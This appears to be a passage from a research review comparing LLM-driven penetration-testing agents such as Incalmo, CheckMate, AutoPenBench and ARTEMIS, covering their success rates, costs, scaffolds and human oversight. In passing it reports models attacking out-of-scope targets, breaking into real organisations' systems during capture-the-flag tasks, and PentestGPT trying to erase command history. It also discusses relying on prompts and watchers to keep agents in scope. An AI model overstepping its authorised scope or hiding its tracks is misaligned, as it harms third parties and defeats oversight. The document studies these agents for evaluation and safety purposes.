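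On the Equifax network, the model scanned the external servers and took over one that didn't help it get any further. It then took over another, found the database passwords there, and used them to reach the databases and copy out the data.

### Results on forty networks

For the main comparison, Singer and colleagues used 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. They designed ten by hand, partly from reports of real breaches, and generated the other 30 with a program that placed known weaknesses along a path to each target. A second program checked that every target was reachable. The networks had no defenders. Incalmo and the shell agent both used Sonnet 4 and had five trials per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

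A critical asset in these tests is a sensitive dataset or an important host. The table shows the number of networks on which each system met four standards:

| Standard | Incalmo | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At least one asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every asset, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

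The paper's headline figure of 37 uses the most lenient standard, which requires only one asset in one of five attempts. But Incalmo's lead is very large by any of these measures. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

All three networks on which Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside the network. The model didn't seem to account for the possibility that a scan from a different position could give different results. On other networks, it sometimes stopped after obtaining one asset without querying the attack graph service for further routes. These were planning failures, since the vocabulary already contained the necessary tasks.

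The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because Incalmo's programs came with working exploits while the shell agent had to find or write its own. In June 2025, Anthropic, which helped develop Incalmo, acknowledged that the developers had built some of its tools for the research scenarios and that real networks would require new ones.

### What the vocabulary and the services contributed

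Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo's components on the ten original networks with ten models. The complete system succeeded on six to nine networks, depending on the model.

They then replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrow ones, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit, and kept the services. No model succeeded on any network. The narrow tasks mirrored the library that Incalmo's programs use, so the models still had ready-made exploits and did not have to write shell commands, but they lacked a program to combine the small steps. This fits the PentestGPT v2 ablation, in which adding typed wrappers around single tools did not lead to any more compromised hosts on GOAD.

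The version with narrow tasks also did worse than the shell agent, which obtained some data on two of these networks. Restricting what a model can do may therefore hurt performance if the model still has to plan every small step.

In another version, the models had the five broad tasks but couldn't query the environment state or attack graph services. They succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The task programs still used both services, so this experiment measures only the value of the models' own access to them. Removing the services from the whole system might have reduced success much more.

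A further experiment used language models instead of programs to carry out tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 both planned the attack and carried out all five kinds of task, with up to ten interactions per task, it succeeded on none of three networks. When it replaced only the program for lateral movement, it succeeded on all three. An attack needs several kinds of task to work in sequence, so a model that performs each one fairly well can still fail overall.

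Incalmo also made small models much more useful. Between them, the small models succeeded on nine of the ten networks with Incalmo, while the larger models succeeded on two with a shell. But the programs couldn't make up for every planning mistake. In one trial, Claude Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 external web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes.

### Newer models without Incalmo

Anthropic later compared older and newer models on the Equifax network. With only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for files, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped before scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5, also with only a shell, identified the web server's weakness from memory, wrote a working exploit and obtained data, but in only two of five trials.

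Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress with a shell on five of the nine networks in this round of tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* nevertheless concludes that specialised scaffolds "become less necessary" as models improve. The Equifax result supports this, but the model succeeded in only two of five trials, much less consistently than an older model using Incalmo did on most of Incalmo's 40 test networks. These tests date from 2025, so they don't show how much Incalmo would help current models.

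### Classical planning

Incalmo's remaining failures came from leaving the overall strategy to the model. Classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, handles strategy with explicit rules. The planner keeps a set of facts called the state. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, facts that become true afterwards.

Suppose the goal is to post a parcel:

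| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pack the box | You have the item and a box | The parcel is packed |
| Weigh the parcel | The parcel is packed | You know the weight |
| Buy postage | You know the weight | The parcel has postage |
| Post the parcel | The parcel is packed and has postage | The parcel is on its way |

If you start with the item and a box, packing is the only possible action. A classical planner can link each action's effect to the next action's precondition and find the whole sequence before anyone packs anything. It will never produce a plan that posts the parcel without postage, and it can find a valid sequence if one exists.

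Classical planning requires complete information about the starting state and the effects of every action. A penetration tester has neither, because the result of a scan is unknown until it finishes. Other planners represent this uncertainty with probabilities, but the calculations become too large on realistic networks, and it is hard to estimate reliably how likely an exploit is to work.

### The Planner-Executor-Perceptor scheme

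*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides a penetration-testing system into a planner, an executor and a perceptor, which converts the executor's output into a form the planner can use. An LLM planner can read raw output and may not need a separate perceptor, but a symbolic planner needs one.

CheckMate, the system they built on this scheme, adapts classical planning to incomplete information. It works as follows:

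1. The planner starts with the known facts, such as the target's address.
2. If a known sequence of actions leads to the goal, CheckMate carries it out. Otherwise, the planner lists the actions whose preconditions are true.
3. A language model chooses one action from the list.
4. An LLM agent runs it, using a prompt that fixes the tool and the structure of the command. The planner fills in values such as the address.
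5. If the action's effects are known in advance, the planner adds them to the state. If not, the perceptor translates the output into new facts, using fixed rules for structured output and a language model for ordinary text.

CheckMate then repeats the process until it reaches the goal or runs out of actions. In the parcel example, weighing the parcel might show that it is too heavy for the post, which would make "book a courier" available and "buy postage" unavailable. Similarly, discovering which application a server runs makes the actions for that application available.

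Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the symbolic planner as selecting the next step, but in their published algorithm the language model makes that choice. The planner supplies a complete and valid list. CheckMate therefore takes only part of the planning away from the model, as a comparison with Incalmo shows:

| Job | Incalmo | CheckMate |
|---|---|---|
| List possible steps | Attack graph service, when queried | Symbolic planner, before every choice |
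| Choose the next step | Language model | Language model, from the planner's list |
| Write the command | Conventional program | Fixed template, which an LLM agent runs |
| Interpret the output | Conventional program | Fixed rules or a language model |
| Keep the record | Database | Planner's set of facts |

### CheckMate compared with Claude Code

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 randomly chosen targets from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable applications in containers. They disguised the targets so that a model couldn't recognise them as Vulhub challenges, and tracked each attempt through 11 milestones, from scanning the target to stealing private data.

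CheckMate reached the seventh milestone, an interactive session as an ordinary user, in 88% of attempts. Wang and colleagues report that its success rate was more than 20% higher than that of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the strongest alternative. If that comparison refers to the seventh milestone, Claude Code reached it in roughly 70% of attempts.

PentestGPT, PentestAgent and CAI rarely got past the fourth milestone, which is obtaining an exploit. But they ran on a different model, o4-mini. When Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code on that model, it didn't reach the third milestone on any task, so much of the older systems' disadvantage may come from the model. The scaffold mattered too. OpenInterpreter, another general agent, also failed to reach the third milestone with Sonnet 4.5.

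The efficiency comparison used 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could complete, with the same model for both. Each task was run three times to measure stability. Claude Code's cost and time figures below are calculated from the reported percentage savings.

| Measure | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $0.68 | About $1.45 |
| Average time | 7.75 minutes | About 17 minutes |
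| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

The last two rows give the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Claude Code's coefficient was about 3.5 times CheckMate's for both cost and time.

If the stability test used the same 20 tasks, the difference in success came from five of them. A sign test then gives p = 0.06, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The 100% success rate also doesn't mean CheckMate could solve every Vulhub target.

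### Planning or ready-made commands

Wang and colleagues also gave Claude Code two simpler kinds of help. One version could search a catalogue of more than 14,000 specialised tools and templates, and another kept a structured plan that it updated after every command. All the versions succeeded at least once, so the useful differences are in the median cost and time:

| Version | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
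| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |
| Claude Code with a structured plan | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
| Claude Code with a tool catalogue | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |

CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest, but no version was tested with its predefined actions and without its planner. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the saving came from symbolic planning and how much from ready-made commands.

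One of the paper's examples suggests that the ready-made commands mattered a great deal. CheckMate broke into a messaging server on an unusual port in three steps, while Claude Code took 26. CheckMate's predefined scan checked every port at once. Claude Code abandoned the scanner because it lacked permissions, although it could have rerun the scan with administrator rights, and then searched one range of ports after another until it found the server. It also switched repeatedly between lines of attack, which CheckMate's planner is better placed to prevent. The step counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because one predefined action can include work that takes a general agent several steps.

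The Vulhub targets are also a weak test of symbolic planning's main advantage, which is keeping long sequences of actions consistent. Each target simulates weaknesses in a single application and may offer no way to reach a second host. Incalmo's results are therefore much better evidence about long attacks, even though its planner is a language model.

### What each design prevents

Incalmo's model can't produce a malformed scanner or exploit command, because the task programs write those commands. It can still write a faulty Python function. It can also request an impossible step, such as moving to a host it can't reach, and the problem shows up only when the task fails. The vocabulary doesn't prevent repetition either, as Haiku's second round of infections showed.

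CheckMate's planner leaves out any action whose preconditions are not in its recorded state, so the model can't choose to attack an application that CheckMate hasn't identified. But if the recorded state is wrong, for example because the perceptor misread an application's version, the planner may list actions that can't work. The published algorithm adds facts to the state and never removes any, so a false finding or the record of a connection that has since been lost could keep causing the planner to list the wrong actions.

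The command templates make malformed commands less likely in CheckMate but can't rule them out entirely, because an LLM agent still runs each command.

### When the vocabulary lacks an action

If CheckMate runs out of actions before it reaches the goal, it reports that the challenge is unsolvable, even though actions it lacks might solve it. In the parcel example, if the destination required a customs form and no action produced one, the planner would find no solution, while a person would ask for the form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sets of actions and facts are "too restrictive" for penetration testing. They don't explain why 12% of CheckMate's attempts fell short of the seventh milestone, so it isn't clear how often a missing action was responsible.

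Incalmo has the same limitation. Its main experiments covered only known weaknesses, and the lateral movement program can use a weakness only if its library contains a matching exploit. A general agent can at least try to improvise, as CyberStrike did when it wrote scripts to replace missing tools.

Developers can extend Incalmo by adding tasks or by changing the component that carries out an existing one. For example, an LLM agent could carry out the lateral movement task and try to write a new exploit, while the planner keeps using the same set of tasks. The experiment with Sonnet 3.5 suggests that using LLM agents this way works better for one task at a time than for all five.

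### Whether a fixed vocabulary limits unsafe actions

Neither study measured unsafe actions. Singer and colleagues counted irrelevant steps, but an irrelevant step can be harmless, and a step that helps the attack can be out of scope. Both studies used closed test systems, where an agent had little opportunity to harm anyone.

A fixed vocabulary can exclude some actions. In Singer and colleagues' tests, PentestGPT often tried to delete the command history on the tester's own machine, and none of Incalmo's five tasks does this. But those tasks include installing software on other hosts and copying sensitive data, and either can cause serious harm on the wrong system. If the model makes a mistake, a broad task also does more damage than a single command, especially in a loop over dozens of hosts.

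The vocabulary alone doesn't ensure that the target is right. Caldera, a conventional attack tool that Singer and colleagues also tested, uses no language model and has a library of more than 1,000 predefined actions, yet it frequently attacked its own host. Models also attacked the wrong targets in three incidents that Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes, breaking into real organisations' systems while attempting capture-the-flag challenges.

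However, either system could enforce the scope before it acts. CheckMate could take a list of authorised hosts from the client and require "this host is authorised" as a precondition of every action, so the planner would never offer an action against any other host. Incalmo could check the target of each task before running it. Neither paper describes such a check, and Incalmo names the network to attack in the model's prompt.

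Even with these checks, a model might be able to act outside the vocabulary. CheckMate's executor is an LLM agent that can run commands, and Incalmo's planning functions can use Python's standard library, which can start programs and open network connections. A network owner would therefore also need controls outside the agent, such as a firewall that blocks connections to unauthorised hosts.

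## What human help adds to task success in penetration tests

CheckMate uses a symbolic program for part of the planning, but a person can also do that job. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent that worked alone with one that received its work from a person in small pieces. The autonomous agent solved 7 of 33 tasks (21%), and the assisted agent solved 21 (64%).

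Both agents used GPT-4o at temperature 0. The benchmark has 22 simple exercises, limited to 30 steps each, and 11 tasks built around publicly known vulnerabilities, limited to 60 steps each. Each task ends with a flag.

### What the person supplied

The autonomous agent received the whole task at the start. At each step, the model summarised the record so far, reasoned about the latest result and then wrote the next action. The assisted agent took its steps in the same way, but inside a loop that included a person:

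1. The person types a sub-task, such as finding the target and its services.
2. Before each action, the model judges whether the sub-task is complete. If it isn't, the agent carries on.
3. When the sub-task is complete or has used up its steps, the model writes a report.
4. The scaffold empties the agent's working memory and puts the report in its place.
5. The person reads the report and types the next sub-task.

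The paper gives eight sub-tasks as an example. Six of them divide up the work: find the target, log in under a named account, look for a weak configuration, use it to become administrator, find the flag and submit it. The other two are responses to how the run is going. In one, the agent is told to keep looking. In the other, it is told that it has misused a particular vulnerability, is not yet administrator and should correct the mistake. The agent also learns from this that it has found the right weakness and that only its method is wrong.

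The person never approved or ran a command. The agent could run any command within a sub-task, and the person learned about it from the report. The gain from 21% to 64% therefore measures the value of a human planner and isn't evidence that an approval step would raise success.

### Where the help made a difference

| Tasks | Number | Autonomous | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
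| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Known real-world vulnerabilities | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 33 | 7 | 21 |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the 22 exercises, the assisted agent solved everything the autonomous agent did and seven more. On the real-world tasks, it failed at most one that the autonomous agent solved. Even if it failed one, it did better on 15 tasks and worse on one, which gives p = 0.0005 in a sign test.

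Restarting the autonomous agent a few times might achieve some of the same gain without human help, though. Gioacchini and colleagues report repeated runs only for this agent. On one access-control exercise that it failed in the main comparison, it exploited the weakness in four of ten further runs. (They also report that it detected the weakness in only three of those runs, which is hard to reconcile with four successful exploits.)

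The published success rates for each stage of the real-world tasks show where the autonomous agent fell behind. Converted into numbers of tasks, they are:

| Stage reached | Autonomous | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target | 11 | 11 |
| Identified the vulnerable application | 6 | 11 |
| Identified the vulnerability | 5 | 11 |
| Exploited it | 2 | 9 |
| Read the flag | 1 | 9 |
| Submitted the flag | 1 | 8 |

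The autonomous agent lost five tasks before it had identified the application. Gioacchini and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on what a network scanner reported about each service, when it should have examined the service itself. One sentence from a person can fix that. The next large loss came at exploitation, where the agent often set the exploit's parameters wrongly. (The text gives 40% as the failure rate at this stage, but the other figures fit only if 40% is the success rate.)

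### The twelve tasks that stayed unsolved

The assisted agent failed three tasks each in web security, cryptography and the real-world set, two in network security and one in access control. In one of the real-world failures, the agent exploited the target but ran out of steps before submitting the flag.

In several of the others, the agent seems to have failed to change its approach. In one web task, the weakness was in a database command that updates records, but the agent kept trying an attack suited to commands that read them. In another, it found the right entry point but tried to read files through it, when the flaw would have let it run code. It also failed to intercept traffic between two machines, a kind of task that all three of the original agents in Huang and colleagues' study had failed.

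These failures are a little surprising, because the person could have named the right attack. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, 2025, EMNLP version) assumes that the human tester knows the vulnerabilities. Either the tester held back some of that knowledge or the agent couldn't use it. The paper sets no rule for how much the tester may reveal, so another team could give more or less help and get quite a different score.

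### One exercise in detail

The 2024 version includes full logs of both agents on the easiest access-control exercise, which both solved. The autonomous agent took 17 actions and the assisted agent ten:

| Part of the exercise | Autonomous | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target and its service | 2 | 2 |
| Log in | 7 | 3 |
| Find the weakness | 4 | 1 |
| Become administrator and read the flag | 3 | 3 |
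| Submit the flag | 1 | 1 |

Four of the seven actions the assisted agent saved had little to do with human help. Both agents had been told which account to use. The assisted agent guessed the account's very common password on its second try, while the autonomous agent found and unpacked a password list and ran a guessing tool.

The assisted agent saved the other three actions after the person asked it to look for a weak configuration. It checked the account's permissions immediately, whereas the autonomous agent first looked through two directories and tried to open a protected file. But the autonomous agent's instructions had also told it to find the machine, log in, raise its privileges and look for the flag, in that order, so the person's plan added almost nothing new on this exercise. The difference was that the assisted agent received the plan one part at a time and carried less history.

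The person was still useful at the end, when the assisted agent closed its fourth sub-task without submitting the flag. The sub-task included that step, so the person had to ask again.

### A plan, prior knowledge and a shorter memory

The assisted agent had three advantages: a person chose its next goal, that person knew the answer, and the scaffold cleared the agent's memory between goals. Gioacchini and colleagues attribute the gain to both the smaller sub-tasks and the cleared memory, but did not test them separately. Testing an agent that wrote its own sub-tasks and cleared its memory after each one would have shown how much of the gain required a person.

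Prior knowledge probably explains much of the gain from human help. The human planner in AutoPenBench knew the vulnerability from the start. Bouchari and colleagues' LLM planner had to identify each vulnerability itself, and it made their agent more consistent but didn't increase the number of challenges the agent could solve. The models and tasks also differed, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but a tester facing an unfamiliar network, like the LLM planner, doesn't know the vulnerabilities in advance.

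Gioacchini and colleagues acknowledge that operators may lack the expertise the comparison assumes, and they leave other levels of human support to future work. The comparison also used GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. A current model would probably solve many of these tasks alone, leaving less for a person to add.

### A person who only runs commands

In Lovelace and colleagues' study, by contrast, the operator ran the old PentestGPT's commands but contributed no plan. The operator also described what appeared on screen when a step needed a graphical program, and stopped commands that ran for 30 minutes or were plainly failing. Everything else was left to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

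They ran this system beside the newer autonomous PentestGPT, which used Claude Opus 4.8. The targets were three public practice machines. Two of them, Bob and Tr0ll, have a clear chain of 14 sub-tasks:

| Target | Old PentestGPT with an operator | Autonomous PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved 5 of 5 | Solved 3 of 3 |
| Bob | Solved 0 of 1 (7 of 14 sub-tasks) | Solved 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | Solved 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 sub-tasks) | Solved 3 of 3 |

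The autonomous system was also faster. On Bob it took an average of 27 minutes from start to finish, while the old system's model took 156 minutes for its reasoning, not counting the operator's time.

The comparison doesn't show that removing the operator improved the results, because the operator wasn't allowed to improve them and the model and scaffold changed too. In the autonomous version, code checks the evidence for each finding and a database keeps everything the agent has observed, while the old version trims its conversation to about 40 messages. One model may also have memorised more of the machines' public walkthroughs than the other. The samples are tiny, with only one counted run of the old system on Bob.

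Each of the two systems ran only one model on these targets, so the results can't show how the gap between them changes with newer models. Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through the autonomous version, which would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. The scaffold can clearly matter, since PentestGPT v2, a different successor, did far better than the old PentestGPT with the same recent model. That comparison doesn't isolate the person's role either.

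### Stalls that a planner might have ended

The old system's three failed runs are more informative about human help than its scores are. In all three, the model kept varying an approach that wasn't working. On Bob, it spent about six cycles on the same idea for gaining administrator access and never found the passwords that would have led to it. In one run on Tr0ll, it mistook the contents of a decoy file for a password and spent about ten cycles trying to log in. In the other, it repeated an earlier analysis, then found an important address but mistook it for another kind of address.

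Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the model usually had the evidence it needed but failed to act on it. An operator watching ten cycles of failed logins could have told the model to try something else, much as the person in AutoPenBench told the agent to keep exploring or correct a mistake, but the experiment's rules forbade this. Such a message would have taken only seconds to send, though it is unknown whether it would have been enough.

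Both systems also ran with notes on what they had already examined, to test whether better memory would help. The autonomous system solved all its targets and never repeated a discovery task, with or without the notes, so there was no forgetting for them to prevent. The old system had notes only when attacking Metasploitable 2, which it always solved with or without them. The notes increased its reasoning time per cycle from 99 to 287 seconds. These tests were too short to show whether memory limits agents on longer ones.

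The autonomous version also planned poorly on a longer target. Lovelace and colleagues ran it three times with the newer Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a Hack The Box machine with many linked steps. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining access. Each created more than 50 tasks for surveying and testing the same two exposed services. Two runs recorded no exploitation attempts, and the third recorded four, all unsuccessful. A human planner might therefore still help a strong model on long attacks by making it commit to one approach. However, these runs were exploratory, and none included a person.

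### The same model with and without a person running commands

Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, comes closer to a fair test of the person who only executes, because GPT-4o did the reasoning on both sides. In one condition, a person copied each command that ChatGPT suggested into a terminal and pasted back the unedited output. In the other, an agent called AutoPentest ran its own commands, and a person could refuse them on safety grounds but rarely did. The targets were three easy Hack The Box machines, all released after GPT-4o's training data ended. Each approach had two hours per machine, and only its best run counted:

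| Machine | Sub-tasks | ChatGPT with a person copying | AutoPentest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devvortex | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| Broker | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Codify | 27 | 6 | 7 |

The totals are 12 and 13 of 63 sub-tasks, so having a person carry the commands by hand made no visible difference. That fits the idea that the gain in AutoPenBench came from what the person knew and decided, but the support is weak because the scaffolds differed. AutoPentest had a planner, specialised workers, web search, a browser and a library of security documents, which could have offset some loss from removing the person. Both approaches also got stuck early, which left little room for a difference to appear.

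Henke reports that AutoPentest's model calls cost $96.20 in total, while a month of ChatGPT cost $20. Neither figure includes the person's time. The ChatGPT sessions took about six hours across the three machines, and someone had to relay every command and result. If that person's time was worth more than about $13 an hour, it cost more than the $76 saved by using ChatGPT, although AutoPentest also needed someone on hand to approve its commands.

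### An agent with its human feedback removed

Havard's *Auto-Pentester LLM Research* describes a six-week project at the security company NCC Group that rebuilt AutoPentester, a published design with several cooperating agents. (AutoPentester is unrelated to Henke's AutoPentest.) The researchers removed every point at which the design asked a person for feedback. The rebuilt system used two small open models and attempted cryptography challenges from Hack The Box. For comparison, the team gave the same models the same tools in a simple single-agent loop.

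With Qwen3-8B, the simple agent succeeded in 24% of its trials, while the rebuilt AutoPentester succeeded in none of its 50 and read the challenge in only 6%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the simple agent succeeded in 16% of its trials, and AutoPentester never read the challenge.

In AutoPentester's best run, the agents passed along an error that a person reading the log would have caught at once. They read the challenge and correctly identified the weakness, but the agent that was supposed to write the command wrote an explanation of the solution instead. The scaffold tried to execute this text and returned an error about a missing file. The agent that corrects faulty commands sent the same text again and got the same error. The summarising agent then wrongly reported that a required file was missing, and the planning agent assigned the step again.

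No version of the experiment kept the human feedback, so the zero doesn't show how much removing the person mattered. Havard blames the loss of information between agents and a poor match between the small models and an architecture probably designed for stronger ones. The team had also spent much longer tuning the simple agent's prompts, and had removed AutoPentester's check for repeated tasks because it raised too many false alarms. With a person answering its questions, the system might have recovered from some of these errors, or it might have needed help at nearly every step.

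### Success per minute of human attention

What an operator needs to know is how much success a minute of human attention buys. The calculation is simple:

Minutes per extra success = total minutes of human attention ÷ (successes with help − successes without)

In AutoPenBench, human help raised the success rate from 21% to 64% of the 33 tasks, a gain of 14 tasks, but neither version of the paper gives the minutes the person spent helping. If the person spent five minutes on each of the 33 tasks, each extra success would have taken about 12 minutes of human time. At 30 minutes per task, it would have taken about 71, and a tester who already knew the vulnerability could probably have solved most of the tasks faster alone. Without the minutes, we can't tell whether the agent saved the tester a lot of time or was slower than working by hand.

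A proper measurement would keep the agent, model, tools, targets and budget the same and change only the help:

- The agent works alone, with the memory resets that the assisted version has.
- A person runs the agent's commands and adds nothing.
- The agent receives sub-tasks that someone wrote in advance, with no one present during the run. The benchmark Cybench already uses fixed sub-tasks, as Gioacchini and colleagues point out.
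- A person plans during the run without knowing the vulnerability.
- A person plans during the run and does know it.

The gap between the last two conditions would show how much of AutoPenBench's gain depended on knowing the answer. A condition with fixed sub-tasks would show how much the live person added by reacting to reports. The autonomous agent should also get extra attempts that cost as much as the person's time, since restarting it may be a cheaper way to achieve the same successes.

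Human attention is harder to record than success because it includes reading reports and deciding what to say next, as well as typing. A person who must stay available while the agent works may also be unable to do much else. Testers who attempt the same target under a second condition will remember it from the first, so the study would need several testers, each attempting a given target only once.

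An average would also hide how unevenly human help contributes, since the first minute may help far more than the tenth. One remark during a run of failed logins might save an hour, while a person who reads every report mostly confirms that the agent is doing fine. The timing of interruptions therefore matters. Gioacchini and colleagues list as an open problem whether an agent could decide for itself when to hand over to a human. The stalled runs on Bob and Tr0ll suggest that one signal could be several cycles without a new finding or a different approach.

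## Agents and professional testers on a live university network

In AutoPenBench, a person guided the agent through deliberately vulnerable targets. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents against ten professional testers on Stanford University's live computer science networks. One configuration of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, scored higher than nine of the professionals, and a cheaper configuration scored higher than five.

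### The network and the rules

The networks had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, seven public and five accessible only through the university's VPN. Most hosts ran Unix-like systems, and the rest included a few Windows machines and many kinds of small connected devices. The researchers added no hosts for the test. Every tester, human or agent, got a student-level account and worked from the same kind of virtual machine.

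The professionals each received $2,000 for about ten hours of work over up to four days. Seven of the ten had previously found flaws in software with thousands of users. The professionals could take almost any non-destructive action, but had to ask before taking one that was more likely to cause harm than to be useful.

The agents' prompt listed the authorised addresses and prohibited access to any others. It also required the agents to report, but not carry out, attacks that would disrupt the network. Lin and colleagues don't describe a firewall restricting the agents to the authorised addresses, so these limits depended on the agents following instructions and on people watching them.

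Computer science students on the research team watched every agent session in real time. The university's IT staff had trained them, and they could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. Someone from the IT department also monitored the network's logs.

### How ARTEMIS works

ARTEMIS divides the work as follows:

1. Before the test starts, it turns the assignment into a long, nested task list.
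2. A supervising model works through the list and starts a sub-agent for each job. It can read the sub-agents' logs, send them further instructions or stop them.
3. A separate module writes a prompt for each sub-agent, with suggestions about tools and behaviour. This keeps those details out of the supervisor's context and reminds the sub-agent of the scope.
4. The sub-agent, a modified version of Codex, does the job and reports back.
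5. The supervisor submits any finding to a triage module, which checks it before it reaches the researchers.

If the supervisor declares the test finished while time remains, the scaffold summarises its progress, clears its context and starts a new session, so that a premature decision to stop does not end the run.

The supervisor ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and at most eight, so ARTEMIS could follow up several leads immediately. One professional saw a directory server in a scan, noted that it was worth investigating later and never went back to it. ARTEMIS found a server of the same kind and exploited it right away.

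Lin and colleagues studied this professional's session and then designed their "v2 scaffold". They don't say which of the ranked runs used it. If the best run used it, ARTEMIS had an unusual advantage, because its designers had already watched a strong competitor attack the same network.

### The ranking

Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect and to exploit, plus one to eight points for severity. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, a fifth of the exploit points were deducted from the score instead of the full amount being added. A critical flaw rated 2 for detection, 8 for exploitation and 8 for severity was worth 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

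ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours in each configuration, but only the first ten hours counted. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched the supervisor between five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers also ran Codex, Claude Code, Incalmo, MAPTA (a team of agents for web testing) and CyAgent (a single agent from the CTF benchmark Cybench).

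| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| Professional 5 | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| Professional 3 | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Professional 8 | 4 | 4 | 53.0 |
| Professional 9 | 6 | 5 | 48.0 |
| Professional 10 | 6 | 6 | 39.0 |
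| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Professional 6 | 4 | 3 | 26.4 |
| Professional 7 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo, GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Refused | – | – |
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | Refused | – | – |

The mixed-model configuration's high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would have ranked second by severity alone, and third by either difficulty alone or the number of valid findings.

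ARTEMIS's exact rank is less certain. It would have come third or fourth if it had missed any one of its five critical findings. Professional 4's score also seems to be wrong. The severities in the paper's list of findings add up to 72 points, not the 64 in the ranking, and correcting this would put the tester only 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS. The winner, however, had a head start, having done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine.

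### What the agents cost

The GPT-5 configuration cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed-model configuration $59. Lin and colleagues compare these figures with the average salary of an American penetration tester, which comes to about $60 an hour.

The run that beat nine of ten professionals cost just under $60 an hour, while the $18-an-hour run beat only five. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) wrongly gives $18 as the hourly price of the better result. Slashdot's *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans* gives the correct price and compares it with the $2,000 to $2,500 a day that professional testers typically charge.

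The cheaper configuration, which used GPT-5, made as many submissions as the one with mixed models but had only two-thirds as many valid findings, at 31% of the cost. Lin and colleagues describe this as a similar number of vulnerabilities at about a quarter of the cost. Over the ten scored hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with GPT-5 and $66 with the mixed models. The professionals' fees came to about $290 per valid finding.

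The agents' cost figures cover only the model calls. If the person watching each agent cost $60 an hour, the cost per valid finding would rise to about $130 for both configurations. That would still be less than half the professionals' cost, but using the cheaper models would no longer save money.

### The same model in different scaffolds

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. The comparison with Codex is the most informative because ARTEMIS's sub-agents are a version of Codex. The difference of about 15 points roughly measures the combined effect of the supervisor, task list, generated prompts, sessions and triage.

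Much of that difference may come from ARTEMIS working longer. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. A useful control would have been to restart Codex with a summary of its progress each time it stopped, until ten hours had passed.

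On Cybench, where each challenge has a single target, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of challenges and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. They did not expect a large gain, because ARTEMIS is designed to help agents plan over long tests and adds no security knowledge.

The ARTEMIS paper attributes the gap between its two configurations to the models' security knowledge. This is hard to establish from one run of each, especially since only the mixed configuration switched supervisors between sessions. Sonnet 4 was also the weaker model on Cybench, where it solved 35% of the challenges when run in CyAgent.

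Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance, which the researchers blame on its rigid task structure. The network was far larger and more varied than the simulated ones on which Incalmo had done well. Incalmo also accepted only the list of targets, not the other instructions. Its result of zero suggests that a fixed set of tasks can transfer very badly to a network its designers didn't have in mind.

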